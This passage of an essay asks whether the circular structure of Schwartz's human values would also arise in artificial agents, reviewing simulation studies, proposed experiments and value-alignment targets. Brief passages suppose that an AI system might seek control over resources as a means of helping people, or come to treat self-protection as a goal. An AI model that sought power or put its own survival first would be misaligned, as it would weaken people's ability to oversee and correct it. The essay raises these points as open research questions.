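Artificial agents can develop differences that their designers did not build in. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), artificial fish with identical learning algorithms grew up in the same simulated environment but developed different personalities. The researchers suspect that living in a moving group gave each fish different experiences to learn from. Such a population would be a good place to look for a circular structure of values, because nobody chose how its members should differ.

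### Letting motives evolve

Researchers mostly fixed the social motives in these games in advance. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let such motives evolve in Cleanup and a similar apple-harvesting game. They gave agents a small network that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an extra reward. The network's weights mutated at random, and the program copied the more successful versions.

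When each agent had its own network and played with random partners, its success depended on the apples it collected itself. The evolved motives were largely selfish, and in Cleanup the agents did no better than agents with no social motive. Cooperation appeared when the program matched cooperative agents with each other, and also when all five players shared one network and the program selected networks by the group's score. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) notes that these results agree with evolutionary theory.

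Something like benevolence can therefore arise without human text, but only where selection rewards it. The evolved motives also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In the harvesting game, the network developed two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed a reason to stop others from taking too much. If one social motive takes a different form in each game, it seems less likely that all agents would share a whole circle of values. But this is weak evidence, since there were only two games and the designers let motives depend only on players' rewards.

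Newer simulations have richer motives but usually start from human ones:

- *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) writes Schwartz's ten values directly into its agents, as a list of ten weights.
- *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) gives a household agent seven values adapted from Schwartz's list, including a new one for the enjoyment of everyday routines.
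- *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) takes its agents' altruism and fairness from models of human behaviour.
- *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates a community of language models and tells them which of Schwartz's values to prioritise.
- *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a society of language models in which offspring inherit a mutated version of their parent's personality.

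A circular structure of values in any of these agents could come from the designers' choice of values or from the text the language models were trained on. *TerraLingua* comes closest to a society with evolving motives, but its designers chose the traits, and its models learned from human writing what it means to be honest or anxious.

### Agents with several needs

Some agents have several needs that are separate from any social preference. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, gave an agent four needs that, like hunger or thirst, grew more urgent over time. Its environment was a square grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner, and it earned reward for bringing its needs closer to their target levels.

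The four needs in this world form a small circle, though Dulberg and colleagues were not looking for one. An agent that heads from the centre of the grid straight to one corner moves directly away from the opposite corner and at right angles to the other two, so each need has two neighbours and one opposite. This follows entirely from where the designers put the resources, and the needs would have formed a line if all four resources had been placed in a row.

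By the end of training, the agents could keep all four needs near their targets, much as the rover could serve two opposed goals over a week. Every agent also had the same targets, so there were no differences in priorities to map.

A result from Dulberg and colleagues bears on the axis between openness to change and conservation. They compared an agent that learned from its combined needs with one that had a separate learner for each need and added up their preferences. The second agent needed almost no random exploration. When hunger led it to food, for instance, the learner for water learned about places it would not have chosen to visit. Exploration can therefore be a by-product of having several needs, without any motive that resembles stimulation.

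Having needs was not enough to make agents help each other. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that could either eat food or pass it to a partner who had no other source. Both gradually lost energy. An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely passed any food, even when it could see how hungry its partner was. It shared often once the designers added half of the partner's need to its own:

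D = D(own) + 0.5 · D(partner)

If it could also see the partner's energy level, it learned to share at the moments when its partner most needed food.

In this game the partner could never share in return, so selfish agents had no reason to share. But Yoshida and Man found the same result in a world where either agent could be injured and would then depend on the other for food. These agents had needs of their own and a partner in need, but they developed nothing like benevolence. This is modest evidence against the idea that the social half of the circle arises in any agent that lives among others.

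None of these studies measured whether an agent's full set of motives formed a circle. Nobody has yet obtained the result that would raise belief to 75 per cent in the illustration, or the corresponding negative result.

### Three experiments

Three experiments would help to separate the explanations. The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | General explanation | Human-specific explanation |
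|---|---|---|
| Agents with varied reward weights, in worlds with different numbers of trade-offs | Two dimensions dominate the agents' motives in nearly every world, with goals all the way round | The number of dimensions follows the number of trade-offs in each world |
| A language model trained on text without talk about values, then on tasks with several goals | A circle appears about as clearly as in a model trained on ordinary text | The circle is much weaker or absent |
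| The same model before and after long reinforcement learning | The circle persists or becomes clearer whatever the tasks, though values may change places | The inherited circle persists only where the tasks support it, and otherwise fades or takes another shape |

**Varied agents in varied worlds.** Researchers would give each agent ten goals and a reward that is a weighted sum of its progress on all of them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this arrangement. They would draw the weights independently for several hundred agents, so that the population's motives start with no structure. The weights would then evolve, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and the researchers would record which ones rose and fell together.

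The worlds should vary in the number of independent trade-offs they contain, from two to ten. A circle in a world with two would prove little, for the reasons given earlier, so the worlds with more are the informative ones. If a world has five equally important trade-offs and the agents' motives merely reflect them, the best two-dimensional map should capture about 40 per cent of the variation. If the motives form a circle, it should capture nearly all of it. The researchers could then move the agents to a world where the goals no longer conflict. If agents still neglected one goal whenever they pursued its former opposite, the conflict would have become part of their motives or habits.

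Equally altruistic agents can behave differently, so the measurements need some care. Villin and Dimitrakakis report in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that placing agents in different groups makes it possible to distinguish their intrinsic rewards from their altruism. Researchers would also have to keep results for every agent. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues point out in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) that reinforcement learning studies usually report only the best agent or the average, which discards the individual differences that make up a circle. Training agents at the necessary scale is manageable, since McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 92 populations of 30 agents for each of their games.

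**Text without values.** A second team would take a large body of text, remove passages that praise, blame or discuss what matters in life, and train a language model on the rest. They would train a control model on the same amount of ordinary text. They would then train many copies of each model on the same set of tasks with several goals, varying the reward weights between copies so that their priorities differed. The filtered model might not understand words such as "benevolence", so the test would have to use choices between concrete actions.

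Removing explicit talk about values from a model's training text would still leave indirect evidence of how values conflict. For example, a story about an ambitious woman who loses touch with her friends contains the conflict between achievement and benevolence even if it never mentions either. If the circular structure still appeared after filtering, explicit talk about values could not be its only source, but the model could still have learned it from descriptions of human lives. Training a model only on computer code, mathematics and descriptions of nature would reduce this problem, but the model would know so little about people that researchers might struggle to test it on social values.

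The two-copy experiment in the previous section would show whether experience can shift one pair of values. Testing the whole circle requires measuring all ten values in perhaps 50 copies, before and after training each copy on a different mixture of long tasks. Researchers would then map the changes, as Bardi and colleagues did with people. They should include tasks that reward helping and achievement together, because these tasks would distort the inherited circle.

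*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) offers a possible measure. It places agents in working software environments where two values conflict and records what they do, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. However, a forced choice makes every pair of values appear to conflict. The tests would also need situations where one action can serve both values, to show which pairs the agent treats as compatible.

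If the circle became clearer after reinforcement learning, it could still come from human text. Reinforcement learning adds no new human text, but it can strengthen a character the model has already learned from text, and that character might have human values. The general explanation would gain much more support if copies of the model trained on very different tasks all developed a circle with the same new order, one that appears in neither human surveys nor the original model.

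## What the answer changes for value-learning targets

Designers already use Schwartz's values as targets for AI systems, although nobody has run the experiments that would show whether the values of such systems form the same circle. The circle needs to hold only for people if a system uses it to work out what a person values, but it must also hold for the system if designers use it to predict how the system's own values will behave.

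### Ten priorities from three numbers

Adding a person's average rating m to the cosine model described earlier gives their rating of each value:

m + a · cos(θ − φ)

Three numbers, the average m, the peak direction φ and the strength a, are therefore enough to predict all ten ratings. Suppose the values are evenly spaced, 36° apart, the person's peak is at benevolence, and a is 1. The table shows the predicted ratings minus the average, with the values in Schwartz's original order.

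| Steps from benevolence | Values | Predicted priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Benevolence | 1 |
| 1 | Universalism, tradition | 0.81 |
| 2 | Self-direction, conformity | 0.31 |
| 3 | Stimulation, security | −0.31 |
| 4 | Hedonism, power | −0.81 |
| 5 | Achievement | −1 |

In the amended order, where benevolence and universalism change places, power is directly opposite benevolence and gets −1, while achievement gets −0.81.

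A system could use the model to learn about a new user from very few observations. Suppose someone rates benevolence 5, self-direction 5 and achievement 3. Benevolence and achievement are opposites in the original order, so their average, 4, is the person's average rating. Benevolence and self-direction have equal ratings, so the peak lies halfway between them, at universalism. Benevolence is one point above the average, so the strength must be 1.24 (1.24 × 0.81 ≈ 1). The system can then predict ratings of 5.24 for universalism and 2.76 for power, neither of which the person rated.

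With only three ratings, an error in one can move the predicted peak considerably. If the same person had rated self-direction 4, the predicted peak would have moved by 54°, to a point between benevolence and tradition.

With more ratings, the curve averages out some of the noise. Suppose the random error in each rating has a variance of 1. A system that uses ten ratings unadjusted then has an average squared error of 1, while fitting the curve's three numbers reduces this to 3/10. But real people depart from the curve, as Witte and colleagues found. If the departures have an average square of 0.2, the total error with the curve is 0.5, which is still half the error without it. But after ten rounds of ratings, the error is 0.1 without the curve and 0.23 with it. The circle is therefore most useful when the system has few ratings from a person, and the system should rely on it less as it collects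 more.

### A test on text

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether the circle helps a language model detect values in text. They trained the model on about 45,000 sentences to recognise which of the 19 values each sentence expresses. They placed the values at equal angles around the circle and tried adding this information during training and afterwards.

Researchers penalised a model during training for giving weight to values far from the correct one on the circle. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for perfect answers, rose from 0.293 to 0.296. This gain is within the variation between training runs, and a circle with the values in random order scored almost as high, at 0.295. When the researchers instead treated neighbouring values as partly correct, the score fell to 0.165.

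The researchers then kept the original trained model and adjusted only its final answers, favouring combinations of neighbouring values over combinations of opposites. F1 barely changed, from 0.2934 to 0.2943, but they had chosen the settings to keep it steady. The measure of inconsistency with the circle fell from 0.5634 to 0.5480, compared with 0.5625 for an adjustment based on a random order. However, this measure uses Schwartz's order, so the adjustment based on that order had a built-in advantage.

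Telling a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, about the circle had a similar effect. Its inconsistency fell from 0.576 to 0.563, but its F1 score also fell, from 0.243 to 0.240.

These results are weak evidence against using the circle to infer a person's priorities. Only about 6 per cent of the test sentences expressed more than one value, so relations between values could rarely help. A sentence may also mention freedom and obedience together because they conflict. A better test would use many messages from one person to predict how they rate values they have not mentioned.

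### The same inference about a machine

The inference is riskier when it is about an AI system. Suppose a company tests a system for benevolence and finds that it scores two standard deviations above the average for comparable systems. The company hasn't tested how much priority the system gives to power, but hopes to infer it from that score.

If the circular structure holds in AI systems and priorities follow a normal distribution, benevolence and power have a correlation of −0.81 in the original order, and the chance that this system gives power an above-average priority is about 0.3 per cent. If the two values are unrelated in AI systems, the chance is 50 per cent, and the company has learned nothing about power from its test.

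Even for people, the inference may be much weaker than the ideal circle suggests. The strongest opposition that Steinmetz and colleagues estimated in their successful clusters was a correlation of −0.20, which would make the chance in the example 34 per cent.

Even a system that does not value power for its own sake might seek control over resources to help people, as in the instrumental convergence argument. A high measure of benevolence therefore does not replace a direct test of power-seeking.

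### If the circle is general

If the circular structure also holds for artificial agents, a designer cannot choose the ten priorities independently. In the cosine model, any two opposite values average to the agent's overall level m, so one can rise above m only if the other falls below it. The agent therefore cannot meet a target that places both well above m.

One such proposal, *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024), describes a space with one dimension for each of the ten values. A program reads a model's answer and scores each value 1 if the answer supports it, −1 if the answer opposes it and 0 if they are unrelated. For instance, when a user asks how much hitmen cost, an answer that lists prices scores 1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security.

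Designers choose a target list of ten scores, one for each value, and training rewards the model for answers whose scores are close to the target. Yao and colleagues measure closeness with the Hamming distance, which ordinarily counts the places where two lists differ. An answer that fails to support achievement then loses as much reward as one that wrongly supports power. The reward counts each value separately, regardless of which ones conflict.

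In their main experiment, the target was 1 for achievement, benevolence, universalism, security and conformity, and 0 for the rest. The table compares this target with the nearest profile that the cosine model allows, with the values again in the original order.

| Value | Target | Nearest profile on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 1 | 0.80 |
| Security | 1 | 0.70 |
| Benevolence | 1 | 0.66 |
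| Universalism | 1 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 1 | 0.34 |
| Tradition | 0 | 0.79 |
| Power | 0 | 0.52 |
| Self-direction | 0 | 0.30 |
| Hedonism | 0 | 0.21 |
| Stimulation | 0 | 0.20 |

The nearest profile captures only 19 per cent of the variation in the target, slightly less than the 22 per cent expected for random numbers. An agent whose values had to follow the human circle would give tradition more priority than benevolence, and power more than achievement. The comparison is rough, because a 0 in this scheme means an answer has no connection with a value, not that the model gives the value a low priority.

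Training towards the target nevertheless worked fairly well. Alpaca-7B became less harmful than it did when the standard method used the same amount of data, and about as harmless as when the standard method used five times as much. Yao and colleagues also tried targets that focused on a single value. The average distance from the security target fell from 1.00 to 0.51, but the distance from the benevolence target fell only from 0.83 to 0.79.

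The main result may arise because the human circle doesn't constrain such models, or because an assistant has a circle in a different order. An assistant succeeds by helping people within the rules, so achievement could lie beside benevolence and conformity, as it might for family doctors. If the five values in the target were all neighbours, the nearest profile would capture 84 per cent of the variation. To judge a target, the designer therefore needs to know the order of the values in the particular system, not only that every agent has some circle.

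With that order, a designer could forecast side effects. Raising one value by a point should raise its immediate neighbours by about 0.8 and lower its opposite by a full point. The fine-tuning studies described earlier did not find this pattern, but prompting has produced part of it.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked ten language models to express particular values at strengths from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). When they asked for two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up. With opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When they asked for five values at different strengths, the one at +2 dominated. Asking for strong universalism could even reduce conformity when the prompt also asked for some conformity.

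The fall in conformity fits the original order, in which conformity and universalism are 108° apart. In the amended order they are 72° apart and should support each other slightly. Other results fit neither order. When the researchers asked models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other hardly moved, although a circular structure gives no reason for one to fall more than the other. The prompts also resembled those of Rozen and colleagues, so the models may have been portraying a person with these values.

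*VALUEFLOW* assumes a hierarchy instead of a circle. The researchers trained a program to turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts from the same branch of a theory of values. In a hierarchy, two values in different branches are equally unrelated whether they are adjacent or opposite on the circle.

Kim and colleagues also judged the program partly by how close the directions for different values came to right angles. If the circle is real, this standard favors the wrong result. Ten equally spaced values on a circle have an average cosine of 0.61 with each other, ignoring signs, compared with 0 for right angles, so a program that reproduced the circle perfectly would score poorly. Designers who treated the more independent directions from Kim and colleagues' program as separate controls would then overlook how changing one value affects the others.

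### Conflicts that depend on the situation

The moral graph is a target that attaches values to particular situations. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. One person who values honesty might look for ways that others could misread their words, while another might look for the limits of their own evidence, and these are two different values in the graph.

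A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, a graph of the values gained an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The finished graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. A model trained on it would follow the values ranked wisest for each situation.

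This approach assumes that most conflicts between values disappear on closer inspection. Klingefjord and colleagues call many of them "illusory" because people have different situations in mind or have stated a slogan instead of a value. When a conflict remains, people may agree on a third value that balances the two. The researchers left only about 4 per cent of conflicts unresolved.

That assumption fits the idea that practical consequences produce the circle, since two goals can conflict in one situation and support each other in another, but it doesn't fit a fixed circle that applies everywhere. If some conflicts hold in every situation, a designer who relies on the graph will keep looking for a wiser value even though the system has to give something up.

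The low share of unresolved conflicts is weak evidence that such conflicts are rare. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that this could sway participants. All three requests also required only a written answer, which can often serve several values at once. An agent with two urgent tasks and one hour of computing time has less room for compromise.

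Klingefjord and colleagues expect situations in which one side must lose to appear as loops in their graph, where people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A. For these situations they suggest voting or separate models for different people. They found one small loop and ignored its arrows. Someone could test the graph against Schwartz's circle by assigning the graph's 85 values to his categories and checking whether the unresolved conflicts occur mostly between opposite categories.

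### If the circle is specific to humans

If the circular structure is specific to humans, an AI system should learn it as a fact about people but does not need to have it in its own values, just as a travel agent can plan an adventurous holiday for a client without wanting to go.

One method for giving personal advice uses the circle partly in this way. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used questionnaire answers from 959 people in the United States to profile each person on 19 values. When a user asks a question, a program rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the rating by the value's centred score in the user's profile. The two values with the highest products guide the answer.

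Suppose a user asks whether to accept a promotion that would mean moving away from a sick parent. Caring for others and achievement each have a relevance of 1, and personal security has 0.5. If the user's scores for these values are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The model is then instructed to prioritise care and achievement, and to give less weight to security.

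Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the method with 152 varied profiles and scenarios in which two values conflict. Answers matched the users' profiles better when the model received only the relevant values than when it received the whole profile. The whole profile contains more information about how a person's values relate to each other, so selecting the relevant values apparently mattered more than supplying the full structure.

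The method also relies on the model having the circular structure of values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect that steering an answer towards one value will also move it towards neighbouring values and away from opposing ones, which would partly make up for using only two values. If the model lacks this structure, steering an answer towards care will not automatically make it reflect the user's concern for all people, and the designers must add that value separately.

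A description of people's values may be useful even if it has no circular structure. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues used value profiles to predict how 22 demographic groups in the United States answer opinion questions. Schwartz profiles raised average accuracy from 56.5 to 58.6 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but profiles based on duties, such as keeping faith with others, raised it to 59.1. The duty profiles also did better than the Schwartz profiles for GLM-4, but worse for Phi-4. The theory of duties has no circular structure, so the improvement probably comes from knowing what the groups care about.

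Dearnaley's online essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes a broader proposal about what "human values" should mean. It offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley considers this too vague because nobody knows whether the process would reach a single answer. He suggests that AI systems should instead study the preferences that humans evolved, including the compromises that allow people to live in groups.

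On this view, evolved moral intuitions rank some outcomes but leave many others unranked. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but societies differ on how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. That balance resembles the circle's axis between openness to change and conservation, so the proposal leaves some of the circle's trade-offs open. Dearnaley treats these open trade-offs as room for societies to make their own choices.

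The proposal fits the human-specific explanation because it traces values to the evolution of a social animal. Dearnaley argues that an AI system is a tool and should care about human well-being without valuing its own survival for its own sake. The system would learn about the whole circle but adopt only concern for others.

If the general explanation is right, this separation may be harder to maintain. An agent that repeatedly has to choose between protecting itself and helping others could come to treat self-protection as a goal, even if its designers left that goal out. Dearnaley expects language models to start with a related problem, because they learn to imitate people who want to survive.

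The proposal also depends on evolutionary psychology, which is far from complete. Dearnaley concedes that much of the field consists of plausible but untested stories, and he expects AI systems to do most of the remaining research. When evolved preferences harm people in modern conditions, as the taste for sugar does, he would ask what people would want on reflection, which is something like Yudkowsky's idea.

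### If the circle comes from text

If a model learns the circular structure of human values from human writing, that structure might help designers without their noticing. A value-learning target may contain only ten numbers, but the model can use what it has learned to fill in much of what they leave out. For example, if the model is told that a user cares greatly about benevolence and little about power, it may guess that the user also cares about fairness to strangers.

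Later training could change these guesses. If a model spends months on tasks where helping others is the quickest way to succeed, it may start to predict that benevolent users are also ambitious. The target would contain the same ten numbers, but the model would make different predictions from them. Designers who rely on an inherited circle therefore need to measure it again after each major stage of training, or write the relations between values into the target.

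Some inherited values survive further training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are usually built from an existing language model. Those built from Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, such as ambition and independence, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, such as care and cooperation. The difference remained even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the original language models.

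This finding concerns which values a model favours, not whether they form a circle. But it is a problem for any target that designers turn into a reward model. If two companies start from different language models, they could collect the same judgments from the same people and still train their systems towards different values.

### From describing values to choosing them

None of these cases settles what an AI system should value. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes value alignment as a question about the orientation a model should express, with "no unique ground truth". Researchers often skip this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane et al., 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most rely on preferences instead of defining values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2026) reviewed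 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing.

A description of human values can still help in choosing a target. A system that serves people needs information about what they care about, and a circular structure that also appeared in artificial agents would rule out some targets as impossible. But someone must choose among the possible ones. Dearnaley sets moral philosophy aside and asks what an engineer would build if all of humanity were the customer. This already includes a moral decision to count everyone equally.

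He bases that decision on the evolved sense of fairness within a social group and argues that trade now joins nearly all people into one group. A commenter on the essay objects that evolved morality tends to favour one's own tribe. In Schwartz's terms, evolution explains benevolence towards people close to oneself more readily than it explains universalism. If the objection is right, designers who want a system to care about strangers need a reason beyond the fact that people evolved certain feelings.

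The circle also doesn't determine the weights, since a profile that peaks at power fits it as well as one that peaks at universalism. Yao and colleagues suggest taking the weights from a group of people such as sociologists, from a country's survey data, or from the individual user. On the circle, a national average can misrepresent the people it summarizes. If half of a country's people peak at benevolence and the other half peak at achievement, their average profile is flat and matches neither group. If half peak at benevolence and half at self-direction, the average peaks at universalism, which neither group puts first.

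Individual profiles avoid this problem, but they leave open how far a system should adapt to a user who puts power first. Designers could set limits that apply to everyone and let users choose within them, but the circle provides no basis for deciding where those limits should be.

An assistant may also need no self-enhancement values of its own. People need some ambition and concern for status to get by among others, but a company can maintain and pay for an assistant that has neither. Klingefjord and colleagues make the related point that the best values for an AI system in a role such as therapist may differ from those of a human in the same role.

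Leaving out power seems reasonable, since an assistant can be useful without valuing control over people. Achievement is harder to leave out. Yao and colleagues included it in their target to keep the model useful, and when Nie and colleagues trained models to put less weight on achievement, the models scored worse in games. But doing a task well is only part of achievement in Schwartz's sense, which also includes success as judged by society. Designers could reward good work directly without training the assistant to seek recognition.

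The assistant would still need to understand self-enhancement to advise people who want promotion or influence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that self-enhancement values were the hardest to bring out in a model's answers. One possible reason is that training a model not to pursue power or status also makes it worse at helping users who do. If so, designers must check separately what a system values and how well it can represent someone else's values.
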